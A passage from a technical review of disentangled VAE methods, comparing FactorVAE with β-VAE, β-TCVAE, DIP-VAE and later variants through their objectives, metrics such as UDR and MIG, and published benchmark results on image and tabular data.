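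A more serious gap is that DIP-VAE's penalty cannot distinguish a code whose covariance matrix is the identity from any rotation of it, because rotation leaves that matrix unchanged. For example, a code containing the two position coordinates in dSprites satisfies the penalty as well as one containing their sum and difference, if all these quantities are scaled to variance 1. Total correlation distinguishes these codes because the sum and difference are dependent. If the aggregate posterior is Gaussian, however, total correlation cannot distinguish rotations of an uncorrelated, equal-variance code either, because covariance then captures all the dependence.

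Kim and Mnih did not test DIP-VAE because they found neither public code nor enough experimental detail to reproduce it.

### Comparing codes with the prior

The adversarial autoencoder maximises reconstruction log-likelihood minus $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$. This penalises total correlation and dimension-wise KL but does not directly penalise the mutual information between the data and the latents, and the objective is not a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Kim and Mnih weighted the divergence and tuned the weight on dSprites. The model's disentanglement scores were somewhat lower than FactorVAE's, as were those of the variant in the last row of the table.

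The variant penalizes a dimension that encodes a discrete factor for differing from the prior. For example, an ideal dimension for the three shapes in dSprites might have three narrow clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an overall variance of 1. Its divergence from a standard normal distribution is about 1.2 nats. If this dimension were independent of all the others, FactorVAE's added penalty would be zero, but the variant with γ = 35 would still add about 42 nats to the loss for this dimension alone.

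Chen and colleagues also examined the other two weights in β-TCVAE. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. Neither did replacing the normal prior with a flexible one that adapts to each dimension, which has much the same effect as removing the dimension-wise KL. The first result seems to conflict with Kim and Mnih's view that some limit on information is essential. The penalty may matter little at a weight of 1 because the code already carries nearly as much information as it can, as Hoffman and Johnson found on MNIST. Chen and colleagues thought the penalty's effect probably depended on the data set, and they kept its weight at 1 so that the objective would remain a lower bound.

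### AnnealedVAE's rising target

AnnealedVAE does not separate total correlation from the rest of the KL term. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\kappa\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|,$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and the target $C$ increases during training. A β-VAE charges the same price per nat throughout, so it never recovers the detail that a high β removes. AnnealedVAE starts with very little capacity and gradually allows more. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues expected the model to encode the most useful factor first and to add others later without disturbing it.

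They tested the order in a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors and learned only how much noise to add to each. As $C$ rose from 0.5 to 25 nats, the model first split its capacity equally between the two position coordinates. Scale began to appear at about 6 nats. The reconstructions also showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. This result supports the expected order, but it cannot show that a rising target separates the factors, because the model received them already separated.

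Because of the absolute value, the objective also rewards any increase in the KL term while it is below $C$, whichever part of the term increases. A code for dSprites can carry at most 13.5 nats of information, so a KL term of 25 nats must include at least 11.5 nats of total correlation and dimension-wise KL combined. In the simplified model, this excess was all dimension-wise KL because the factors were independent. When an encoder learns the code from images, the objective allows the excess to be dependence between dimensions instead.

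### Later penalties

*Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation* (Xiao and Wang, 2019) keeps FactorVAE's shuffled codes but changes the dependence penalty to the Wasserstein-1 distance between $q(z)$ and the product of its marginals. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. A critic network $f$ replaces the discriminator. The critic is trained to maximise the difference between the average of $f$ over real codes and its average over shuffled codes, while a further penalty limits the slope of $f$.

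Unlike total correlation, Wasserstein total correlation depends on the scale of the code. For example, a code made up of two narrow clouds centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a total correlation of 0.69 nats and a Wasserstein total correlation of about 1. Shrinking the code tenfold leaves the first value unchanged and reduces the second to about 0.1. Xiao and Wang consider this sensitivity to distance an advantage, because a KL divergence can be large even when two sets of samples nearly coincide. However, an encoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking its codes, although the VAE's dimension-wise KL discourages that.

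In their experiments, the new penalty gave a lower reconstruction error than FactorVAE on all three data sets. On dSprites the error fell from 22.6 to 13.8, but the FactorVAE score also fell, from 0.738 to 0.685, as one would expect from a weaker penalty. On 3D Shapes and Cars3D the score rose by about one standard deviation or less.

Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, used dual total correlation, which is also zero exactly when all dimensions are independent:

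$$\mathrm{DTC}=h(z)-\sum_i h(z_i|z_{\setminus i}).$$

Here $h$ is entropy and $z_{\setminus i}$ is the code without dimension $i$. For identical copies of a fair coin flip, total correlation grows by one bit with each extra copy, while dual total correlation stays at one bit. The gradient of dual total correlation requires only the distribution of each dimension given the others, so their model estimates these distributions one at a time without needing the joint density. They chose this approach after finding that a classifier trained to separate Gaussian samples from uniform noise recovered the Gaussian's density well only up to about eight dimensions. FactorVAE's discriminator makes an easier comparison, because shuffled codes are much closer to real ones than uniform noise is.

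*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) introduces FactorQVAE, which keeps the discriminator but makes the latent code discrete. Every latent dimension takes its value from one shared list of numbers, the codebook. The encoder outputs a number for each dimension, and the model selects a codebook entry at random, favouring those closest to that number. The decoder receives the selected values, while the discriminator receives their positions in the codebook, each written as a one-hot vector. Shuffling exchanges whole vectors between images. Because a discrete choice has no gradient, training uses a smooth approximation to it.

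Baykal and colleagues also trained the same model without the total correlation penalty, under the name QVAE, which isolates what the penalty adds:

| Data set | DCI disentanglement, QVAE | DCI disentanglement, FactorQVAE | Squared error × 10⁴, QVAE | Squared error × 10⁴, FactorQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Isaac3D | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| MPI3D | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

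Disentanglement improved on all three data sets, but reconstruction improved only on 3D Shapes. With a second kind of discrete encoder, the penalty increased reconstruction error on every data set and lowered disentanglement on MPI3D from 0.33 to 0.29. The penalty's benefit therefore depends on how the model makes its codes discrete.

Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, questioned whether every pair of dimensions should be independent. They divide the dimensions into groups of equal size, which splits total correlation into two parts:

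$$\mathrm{TC}=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_G q(z_G)\Big)+\sum_G\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z_G)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j\in G}q(z_j)\Big).$$

β-STCVAE splits total correlation into the dependence between groups of latent variables and the dependence within them, and penalises only the first. When each group has one variable, it is the same as β-TCVAE. Larger groups correspond to what the paper calls a coarser granularity. For instance, a group of two could represent orientation as a point on a circle, which avoids the jump from 359 degrees to 0. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE would still penalise this code because the point's two coordinates depend on each other.

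Chen, Xiang and Wang trained more than 100,000 models on five data sets. As the networks grew, the group size that gave the best ELBO first fell and then rose. With a well-chosen group size, β-STCVAE reached a better ELBO than β-TCVAE in every setting except some on dSprites. Part of this advantage follows from the method's definition, because the dependence between groups can never exceed the full total correlation, so the same β imposes a weaker penalty. The researchers also report higher average MIG scores for β-STCVAE, with more variation between runs. However, their main comparison gave β-STCVAE eight groups of two dimensions and most of the other methods eight single dimensions, so its latent code had twice as many dimensions.

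## What comparisons of FactorVAE with its rivals found

Kim and Mnih claimed in 2018 that FactorVAE disentangles better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. To test this, they gave both methods the same encoder and decoder, trained each with ten random seeds at every value of β or γ, and compared average FactorVAE scores with average reconstruction errors. Later researchers repeated the comparison with more methods, data sets and metrics, and found the advantage much less consistent.

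### The 2018 experiments

| | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, best average score | about 0.73 (β = 4) | about 0.82 (γ = 40) |
| dSprites, reconstruction error at that setting | about 45 | about 45 |
| dSprites, best single run | 0.814 (β = 4) | 0.889 (γ = 35) |
| 3D Shapes, reconstruction error at the best average score | 3,570 (β = 24) | 3,515 (γ = 36) |
| 3D Shapes, best single run | 1.00 (β = 32) | 1.00 (γ = 7) |

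On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average disentanglement score was 0.09 higher than β-VAE's at about the same reconstruction error, though the best β-VAE run did about as well as an average FactorVAE run. Kim and Mnih plotted confidence intervals without printing the values, but the best runs give a rough idea of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which implies a standard deviation near 0.05 for each method. The difference between two averages of ten runs would then have a standard error of about 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.09.

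Neither method captured shape reliably. FactorVAE's average score of 0.82 is consistent with missing one of the five factors entirely. Kim and Mnih attribute this partly to the Gaussian code, which is poorly suited to a factor with three unordered values.

On 3D Shapes the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was 55 nats lower. This is 1.5% of the total, which understates the improvement because the 3,515 nats include a fixed amount that no model could remove. The error is a cross-entropy against pixel values between 0 and 1, and for intermediate values even a perfect reconstruction has a cross-entropy above zero.

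FactorVAE did not win on every measure of model quality. For the best-scoring run of each method, Kim and Mnih estimated the log-probability of the data with a tighter bound than the ELBO, using 5,000 sampled codes per image. Higher values are better:

| Data set | Ordinary VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −43.3 | −46.1 | −51.9 |
| 3D Shapes | −3,517 | −3,534 | −3,520 |

On dSprites, disentanglement lowered FactorVAE's log-probability by 8.6 nats relative to an ordinary VAE and β-VAE's by only 2.8. On 3D Shapes, the drops were 3 nats for FactorVAE and 17 for β-VAE. FactorVAE may have scored lower on dSprites because it incurs no extra penalty when its marginals move away from the standard normal prior, while the log-probability depends on how well the prior and decoder together describe the data. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so seed variation could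 account for some of the differences.

When the models generated images from random codes, FactorVAE's samples looked more typical of dSprites, where β-VAE sometimes produced two shapes in one image, but β-VAE's samples looked more coherent on 3D Shapes. Kim and Mnih advise anyone who wants both a good generative model and a disentangled code to use the lowest β or γ among the settings with similarly high disentanglement scores.

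Kim and Mnih also tested InfoWGAN-GP, a stabilised version of InfoGAN, with one three-way categorical variable for the three shapes and four continuous variables for the other factors. This design should have suited dSprites better than an all-Gaussian code. The best run disentangled only scale, and its categorical variable tended to encode position instead of shape. A larger network gave similar results, as did five continuous variables with no categorical one.

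### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2019. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I, DIP-VAE-II and AnnealedVAE on seven image data sets, with six regularisation strengths per method and 50 seeds per strength. Training all 12,600 models took about two and a half years of graphics-processor time. Every model had the same encoder and decoder design, ten code dimensions, a batch size of 64 and 300,000 training steps. FactorVAE's γ ranged from 10 to 100 and β-VAE's β from 1 to 16.

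The ranges of scores for the six methods overlapped heavily. No method was consistently best across data sets and metrics, and no rule for choosing the regularization strength worked in all cases. On Cars3D, a good run with a poor value of γ often scored higher than a bad run with a good value.

To measure how much each choice mattered, Locatello and colleagues first predicted each model's score from its method alone, using least-squares regression, which in this case predicts the average score of the models that share a method. These averages explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over data sets and metrics. The method and the strength together explained 59%. The other 41% was variation between runs that differed only in their seed, so the standard deviation among runs with identical settings was typically about 64% of the standard deviation among all models on the same data set.

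The averages hide large differences between data sets. These are the results for the FactorVAE score:

| Data set | Variance explained by method | By method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 47% | 54% | 46% |
| dSprites with coloured shapes | 52% | 61% | 39% |
| dSprites with a noisy background | 17% | 25% | 75% |
| dSprites with a painted background | 76% | 83% | 17% |
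| 3D Shapes | 14% | 53% | 47% |
| Cars3D | 26% | 42% | 58% |
| SmallNORB | 58% | 81% | 19% |

On dSprites, the method accounts for nearly half of the variance and the strength adds little, which is consistent with a real difference like the one Kim and Mnih reported there. On 3D Shapes, the method explains only 14%, and Kim and Mnih's best average scores for the two methods were similar. A high share for the method does not necessarily mean that one method is especially good, since a single weak method can also separate the averages. AnnealedVAE, for example, did poorly on the painted background.

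The shares of variance explained also depend on the metric. On 3D Shapes, method and strength together explain 78% of the variance in DCI disentanglement and 53% of the variance in the FactorVAE score of the same models. Some of the variance that the analysis attributes to the seed may therefore be noise in the score itself.

Locatello and colleagues list limits of their design. All the data are images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values occur equally often. The researchers fixed the six strengths in advance, so a method may have had a better setting that they did not try. They varied only the strength and the seed. They ran β-TCVAE with batches of 64 instead of the 2,048 used by Chen and colleagues, who had, however, reported little loss from small batches.

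### Independent samples, dependent means

FactorVAE penalises total correlation in codes sampled from the encoder posterior. People who use a trained model generally take the encoder's mean as the code instead, and most disentanglement scores are also computed from the mean. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the means are independent when the samples are. For each model, they fitted one Gaussian to the sampled codes of 10,000 images and another to the means, then computed the total correlation of each. A high value proves that the codes are dependent, but they can also be dependent when the value is low, because a Gaussian fit detects only correlations.

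In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation lowered the total correlation of the samples but substantially raised that of the means. It also raised the total correlation of FactorVAE's means, but less. DIP-VAE-I instead had low values throughout because its penalty acts directly on the covariance of the means.

The total correlation of the sampled code can be much lower than that of the means because the encoder's noise adds to each dimension's variance but not to the covariance between dimensions. For example, if two dimensions of the sampled code each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.1, their correlation is 0.1 and their Gaussian total correlation is 0.005 nats. If noise accounts for 0.85 of each variance, the means have variance 0.15 and the same covariance. Their correlation is then 0.67 and their total correlation is 0.29 nats, nearly sixty times as high.

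Heavier regularisation makes dimensions noisier, so a small covariance that barely raises the penalty can correspond to a strong correlation between the means. The effect should be largest in dimensions that have almost collapsed, where nearly all the variance is noise. FactorVAE keeps the mutual information penalty at its normal weight, so it adds less noise than a high β does, which may be why its means were less affected.

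Kim and Mnih found in their 2018 paper that a higher γ lowered the true total correlation on dSprites. Locatello and colleagues, however, found no decline as γ rose, although the values for FactorVAE's samples were low on every data set except SmallNORB. Their smallest γ was already 10, which may have removed most of the correlation that a Gaussian fit can detect.

### Choosing a model without labels

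FactorVAE's runs vary so much that a user has to choose a good run as well as a good γ. Locatello and colleagues first tried to make these choices using quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the codes. None correlated with disentanglement consistently enough.

After testing transfer between metrics, they tested whether settings chosen on labelled data transfer to other data sets. Each of 10,000 trials compared a new run at the best-scoring settings with a model picked at random. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the new run did at least as well. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

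| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Good settings clearly exist, given the 80.7% result, but finding them this way requires labels for the same data set. With labels only for another data set, the informed choice wins about six times in ten, even when the metric stays the same. Settings transferred well from dSprites to its coloured version, which is nearly the same data. Even with a well-chosen setting, the user cannot tell a good seed from a bad one.

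Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to do this without labels. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that runs which disentangle the data arrive at the same code, apart from the order and sign of the dimensions, while runs that mix the factors each do so differently. It scores a model by its agreement with others:

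1. Train many models with the same settings and different seeds.
2. Encode the same images with two of the models, $i$ and $j$, and compute the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every dimension $a$ of the first and every dimension $b$ of the second, ignoring signs. The preferred version uses the weights of a sparse linear regression, and a simpler one uses rank correlations.
3. Count only informative dimensions, meaning those with an average KL divergence from the prior above 0.01 nats.
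4. Compute the agreement of the pair, and take the median over all the pairs that include a given model.

With $d_i$ and $d_j$ informative dimensions in the two models, and the outer sums running over those dimensions only, the agreement is

$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij}=\frac{1}{d_i+d_j}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right].$$

Each term is high when a dimension closely matches one dimension of the other model and none of the rest. Suppose both models have two informative dimensions, with similarities of 0.9 between matching dimensions and 0.1 between the others. Every term is then 0.81/1.0, so the agreement is 0.81. If one model's code is instead a 45-degree rotation of the other's, all four similarities are about 0.7. Every term is then 0.49/1.4, so the agreement falls to 0.35.

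Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four metrics that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparison covered models across all settings. The four metrics correlated with one another at 0.67, only slightly more strongly than UDR correlated with them. UDR was useful even with five comparisons per model. For β-VAE on dSprites, its correlation with the metric of Higgins and colleagues was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

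UDR also rates FactorVAE less favourably than the FactorVAE score does. On dSprites, none of the FactorVAE models ranked highly under UDR, whereas β-VAE models did better as β increased. In one example, a β-TCVAE model and a β-VAE model had similar FactorVAE scores, 0.774 and 0.751, but UDR values of 0.444 and 0.607. In latent traversals, the β-VAE model separated the factors visibly better, which is consistent with its higher UDR. FactorVAE's win on dSprites in Kim and Mnih's experiments may therefore depend partly on the metric they used.

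Runs can agree without being disentangled, though. If a method mixed two factors in the same way on every run, UDR would still give it a high score. UDR also doesn't penalise missing factors, and Duan and colleagues report that models which learn only some of the factors often score higher than those which learn them all. It cannot identify a single good run among bad ones, because it scores each run by its agreement with the others. It also requires many trained models for each setting, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

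On the other hand, UDR avoids the arbitrary choice of coordinates that every labelled metric depends on. Colour, for example, has several equally good sets of coordinates, such as red, green and blue or hue, saturation and brightness. A labelled metric gives high scores only for the set that the data set's makers chose, while UDR gives them for whichever set the models consistently learn.

### Usefulness for later tasks

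One hope for disentangled codes was that later tasks would need fewer training examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees to predict the true factors from the codes. For each model, they divided the average accuracy after 100 training examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A ratio near 1 means that the extra examples hardly helped.

More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio of accuracy after 100 examples to accuracy after 10,000. 3D Shapes was a partial exception, as boosted trees learned somewhat more efficiently there from codes with high DCI disentanglement or MIG. The ratio is an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a code with no useful information gives equally poor accuracy at both sample sizes and so has a ratio close to 1. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios for this reason.

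Disentanglement was associated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes. Locatello and colleagues caution that the metrics may partly measure how much information a code contains, and more information would improve accuracy whether or not the code separated the factors. Their test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the results do not show whether disentangled codes help with combinations of factors missing from the training data, as Higgins and colleagues had also hoped.

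Other tasks gave more encouraging results. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) lists fair classification, abstract visual reasoning and data from real robots as areas where researchers had since found disentanglement useful. For fair classification, Duan and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.72 between fairness and disentanglement scores that use labels, and they found a correlation of 0.8 between fairness and UDR. They also tested codes in COBRA, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. UDR had a correlation of 0.56 with the agent's learning speed, and the agent with the best-ranked code needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate than the one with the worst-ranked code. These are correlations across trained models, so they don't separate the effect of disentanglement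 from that of other differences between the codes.

### Image comparisons since 2025

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of autoencoder on five image data sets with three seeds each. They used one setting per method, with β = 4 for β-VAE and γ = 10 for FactorVAE. The table gives averages and standard deviations over seeds. The disentanglement metric is DCI disentanglement for all data sets except MPI3D, which uses MIG because some of its DCI values were infinite.

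| Data set | Ordinary VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.100 ± 0.019 | 0.305 ± 0.129 | 0.104 ± 0.019 | 0.090 ± 0.016 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.669 ± 0.088 | 0.805 ± 0.011 | 0.749 ± 0.031 | 0.681 ± 0.051 |
| MPI3D (MIG) | 0.085 ± 0.008 | 0.049 ± 0.005 | 0.079 ± 0.008 | 0.088 ± 0.006 |
| SmallNORB | 0.268 ± 0.005 | 0.223 ± 0.005 | 0.243 ± 0.023 | 0.268 ± 0.007 |
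| Celebrity photographs | 0.099 ± 0.006 | 0.087 ± 0.013 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 0.081 ± 0.011 |

The last column serves as a control, because when all three weights in β-TCVAE equal 1, the estimated densities cancel and the objective is that of an ordinary VAE. Any difference between the first and last columns is therefore noise from the seeds and the training procedure. On the celebrity photographs this noise is 0.018, so FactorVAE's shortfall of 0.021 there is little evidence of a real difference. On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, FactorVAE differs from the ordinary VAE by less than the standard deviation of the ordinary VAE's runs. On SmallNORB the difference is about one standard deviation of FactorVAE's runs.

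β-VAE's losses on MPI3D and SmallNORB are several times larger than the seed variation. Its gain on dSprites is large but less certain than it looks. Roy and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.176 to 0.434, which is just the average plus or minus one standard deviation. A standard interval from three such runs would extend about 0.32 either side of the average and would include zero.

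They name FactorVAE as the best method on MPI3D, but their own figures show higher MIG values for the ordinary VAE and for DIP-VAE-II, at 0.105. They used γ = 10, far below the 35 to 40 that worked best for Kim and Mnih on dSprites. Their comparison therefore shows that FactorVAE does little on MPI3D at an untuned setting, but not that it cannot beat a VAE.

FactorVAE is still a baseline for methods that do not rely on independence. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) exchange parts of the codes of two images and train the encoder so that the mixed codes decode to realistic images. They report that their method had the highest DCI disentanglement in their comparison. On Cars3D, they list a FactorVAE score of 0.906 for FactorVAE but a DCI disentanglement of only 0.161, so a code can score very high on the first metric while most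 of its dimensions still respond to several factors.

Some new work still reports only selected runs. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that different seeds produce markedly different codes. It trains every model with ten seeds but gives results only for the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, and it acknowledges that this is a best case. The selected seed differs between model families. Locatello and colleagues found that reconstruction error, among other quantities, is unreliable for picking disentangled runs.

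### Tables and recommendation data

Comparisons on data other than images favour FactorVAE more clearly, though for its reconstructions more than its disentanglement. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained five methods on four tables of ordinary records, again with one setting per method and three seeds. β-VAE had β = 4, FactorVAE γ = 10, and β-TCVAE a weight of 6 on total correlation. The mean squared reconstruction errors were:

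| Table | Ordinary VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.477 ± 0.022 | 0.514 ± 0.006 | 0.716 ± 0.042 | 0.951 ± 0.000 |
| Credit default | 0.246 ± 0.014 | 0.247 ± 0.003 | 0.380 ± 0.007 | 0.523 ± 0.012 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 ± 0.028 | 0.345 ± 0.011 | 0.616 ± 0.010 | 0.791 ± 0.141 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 ± 0.013 | 0.370 ± 0.016 | 0.474 ± 0.026 | 0.867 ± 0.115 |

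Compared with the ordinary VAE, FactorVAE's reconstruction error was at most about 16% higher, while β-VAE's was about 2.0 to 2.7 times as high. In every table, the differences between FactorVAE and β-VAE are far larger than the variation between seeds. This advantage is expected from FactorVAE's design, because its extra penalty does not directly limit how much information the latent code carries about the input.

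The choice of β probably explains much of β-VAE's failure, though Roy and colleagues attribute it to the nature of tabular data. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels and the credit table has 23 columns, so the reconstruction term covers far fewer values on the credit table while the KL penalty stays the same. With a ten-dimensional code, β = 4 is about 180 times stronger on the credit table than on dSprites under the rescaling that Higgins and colleagues recommend. β-VAE might have reconstructed the tables much better with a smaller β.

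The settings that Lang and colleagues chose in 2026 support this. Across tabular data, gene-expression data and images, their β for the β-VAE baseline ranged from 0.03 to 150, a factor of 5,000, while their γ for FactorVAE ranged only from 0.7 to 10. On several tabular datasets they set β below 1, which regularises less than an ordinary VAE. A user who moves to a new kind of data may therefore find a workable γ more easily than a workable β.

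β-TCVAE's errors are harder to explain, since it has the same objective as FactorVAE and had a lower total weight on total correlation, 6 instead of 11. One possibility is that its estimate from a batch of 256 mistakes information for dependence. Another is that FactorVAE's discriminator underestimated the dependence and so penalised it too weakly.

The good reconstructions did not come with better disentanglement. After correcting for the number of tests, Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in MIG between any two methods. On the tables, the ordinary VAE had the highest average MIG, 0.146, compared with 0.090 for FactorVAE. MIG also did not predict how well a simple classifier could use the codes. Its correlation with classification accuracy was 0.11 across all 75 models, including 15 trained on dSprites.

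A study of recommender systems raises doubts about disentanglement scores. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce earlier results for models that predict which items a person will like. For β-VAE, recommendation quality came within 9% of the original, but the disentanglement scores differed greatly, even when the researchers computed them with other classifiers. In their own comparison, PureSVD, a linear matrix factorisation with no disentanglement penalty, scored highest for disentanglement on two of the four data sets.

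## Attempts to gain disentanglement without losing reconstruction

Information theory allows a code to separate the factors and also reconstruct the data accurately. An ideal code for dSprites could carry all 13.5 nats in independent dimensions. Every model faces a trade-off between information and reconstruction, and β-VAE links disentanglement to that trade-off by penalising information and dependence together. Later methods have tried several ways to remove this link, and their measured success depends partly on what their comparisons held equal.

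### Changing the KL weight during training

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicVAE*, claim to remove the trade-off by starting with a very high β and lowering it as training proceeds. On dSprites, β starts at 150, which keeps the KL term close to zero. A target for the KL term then rises from 0.5 to 20 nats, by 0.15 nats every 6,000 steps, which takes about 780,000 steps. A feedback controller adjusts β so that the KL term follows the target:

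$$\beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+K_p\big[S(-e_t)-S(-e_{t-1})\big]-K_i\,e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the target minus a moving average of the KL term, $S$ is the logistic function, and $K_p=0.01$ and $K_i=0.005$ are constants. When the KL term is below its target, the last part of the formula lowers β, so the code can store more information. The target's slow rise is meant to bring factors into the code one at a time, since two that enter together may end up mixed. AnnealedVAE also has a rising target, but its penalty weight stays large throughout, whereas β in DynamicVAE ends below 1.

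Shao and colleagues scored the models with RMIG, a more robust version of the mutual information gap. Over five seeds on dSprites, DynamicVAE averaged 0.478, FactorVAE 0.476 and an ordinary VAE 0.045. DynamicVAE's reconstruction error was about 11.8, close to the ordinary VAE's and much lower than FactorVAE's. DynamicVAE and the ordinary VAE also ended training with similar objectives, yet DynamicVAE's RMIG was about ten times higher. Early training apparently determined how the code arranged the factors, and later training added detail without rearranging them. In line with this, RMIG stayed stable late in training while the reconstruction error fell.

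The comparison with FactorVAE is weaker because it used only γ = 10, far below the values that worked best for Kim and Mnih on dSprites. DynamicVAE also did not separate all the factors well. Its gaps were about 0.72 for each position coordinate and 0.65 for scale, but only 0.20 for shape and 0.10 for orientation.

Part of the trade-off may also have shifted to image generation. The KL term is 20 nats, but a dSprites code can carry at most 13.5 nats of information about the image, so at least 6.5 nats come from mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Codes drawn from the prior may therefore fall in regions where the decoder has had little training.

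*L-VAE* (Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural, 2025) retested DynamicVAE on dSprites and got a very different result. DynamicVAE's reconstruction error was 31.57, against 12.46 for an ordinary VAE and 25.04 for β-VAE with β = 2. The retest used fully connected networks, five-dimensional codes and at most 300,000 training steps. If it kept the original schedule, the KL target would have reached only 8 nats by then, which could explain the high error. The retest therefore suggests that DynamicVAE needs long training or careful tuning, but it doesn't refute the original result.

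L-VAE, their own method, learns the weights of the two loss terms along with the networks. With $R$ for the reconstruction error and $K$ for the KL term, it minimises

$$\frac{R}{a}+\frac{K}{b}+a+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned positive numbers. The ratio $a/b$ plays the role of β. For fixed $R$ and $K$, the best values are $a=\sqrt R$ and $b=\sqrt K$, so the learned β tends towards $\sqrt{R/K}$. This depends on the relative sizes of the two losses and has no direct connection with disentanglement.

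Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues gave all the models for a data set the same architecture and as many code dimensions as the data set had factors. They used the disentanglement metric of Higgins and colleagues to choose the batch size and training length. Falcor3D shows a rendered living room, and Isaac3D shows a rendered robot arm in a kitchen.

| Data set | Learned β | Squared error: VAE | β-VAE | L-VAE | FactorVAE score: VAE | β-VAE | L-VAE |
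|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.39 | 12.46 | 25.04 | 21.14 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MPI3D | 1.05 | 11.21 | 15.31 | 10.79 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Falcor3D | 2.34 | 215.03 | 105.17 | 97.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Isaac3D | 0.95 | 13.37 | 17.08 | 12.97 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

L-VAE reconstructed better than β-VAE on every data set, but the β-VAE baseline was limited to β = 2 or 4. On dSprites, L-VAE's error was still 70% higher than the ordinary VAE's. Oddly, the ordinary VAE had twice the error of a β-VAE with β = 4 on Falcor3D. The training length was chosen by disentanglement, which may have stopped some runs before they had learned to reconstruct well.

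In an ablation that gives a fairer comparison, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues trained a β-VAE with β fixed at the ratio L-VAE had learned. This β-VAE had a lower reconstruction error than L-VAE on three data sets and an almost identical one on Falcor3D. Its FactorVAE score was lower on dSprites and Isaac3D, equal on MPI3D and much higher on Falcor3D, at 0.65. L-VAE's better reconstructions thus came mainly from a smaller β, and learning the weight during training had no consistent effect on disentanglement.

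### Adding a second reconstruction term

Vu and colleagues proved that when a linear-Gaussian model learns its decoder noise (in their case a full covariance matrix) instead of holding it fixed, any β above 1 leaves the code with no information about the input. They based their remedy on this theorem.

The axis with variance $v=4$ in the earlier linear example shows why. With β = 4 and the noise fixed at $s=0.1$, its squared error was $\beta s=0.4$. If the model can also learn $s$, then $s$ rises to 0.4 to match this error. That raises the best error to 1.6, so $s$ rises to 1.6. Now $\beta s=6.4$ exceeds the axis's variance of 4, and the dimension collapses. With β = 1.1, the same thing happens over more rounds.

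The general proof follows the matrix $B_t$ that turns an observation into the mean of its code after $t$ rounds of such updates. If $S_t$ is the covariance of the encoder's noise, then

$$B_{t+n}=\beta^{-n}\,S_{t+n}\,S_t^{-1}B_t.$$

The encoder's noise variance never exceeds 1 in any direction, so $B$ shrinks to zero at least as fast as $\beta^{-n}$.

The rate-distortion inequality $H-D\le I(x;z)\le R$ from Alemi and colleagues gives another way to see the result, with $R$ now standing for the rate. It implies

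$$-(D+\beta R)\le -H-(\beta-1)\,I(x;z).$$

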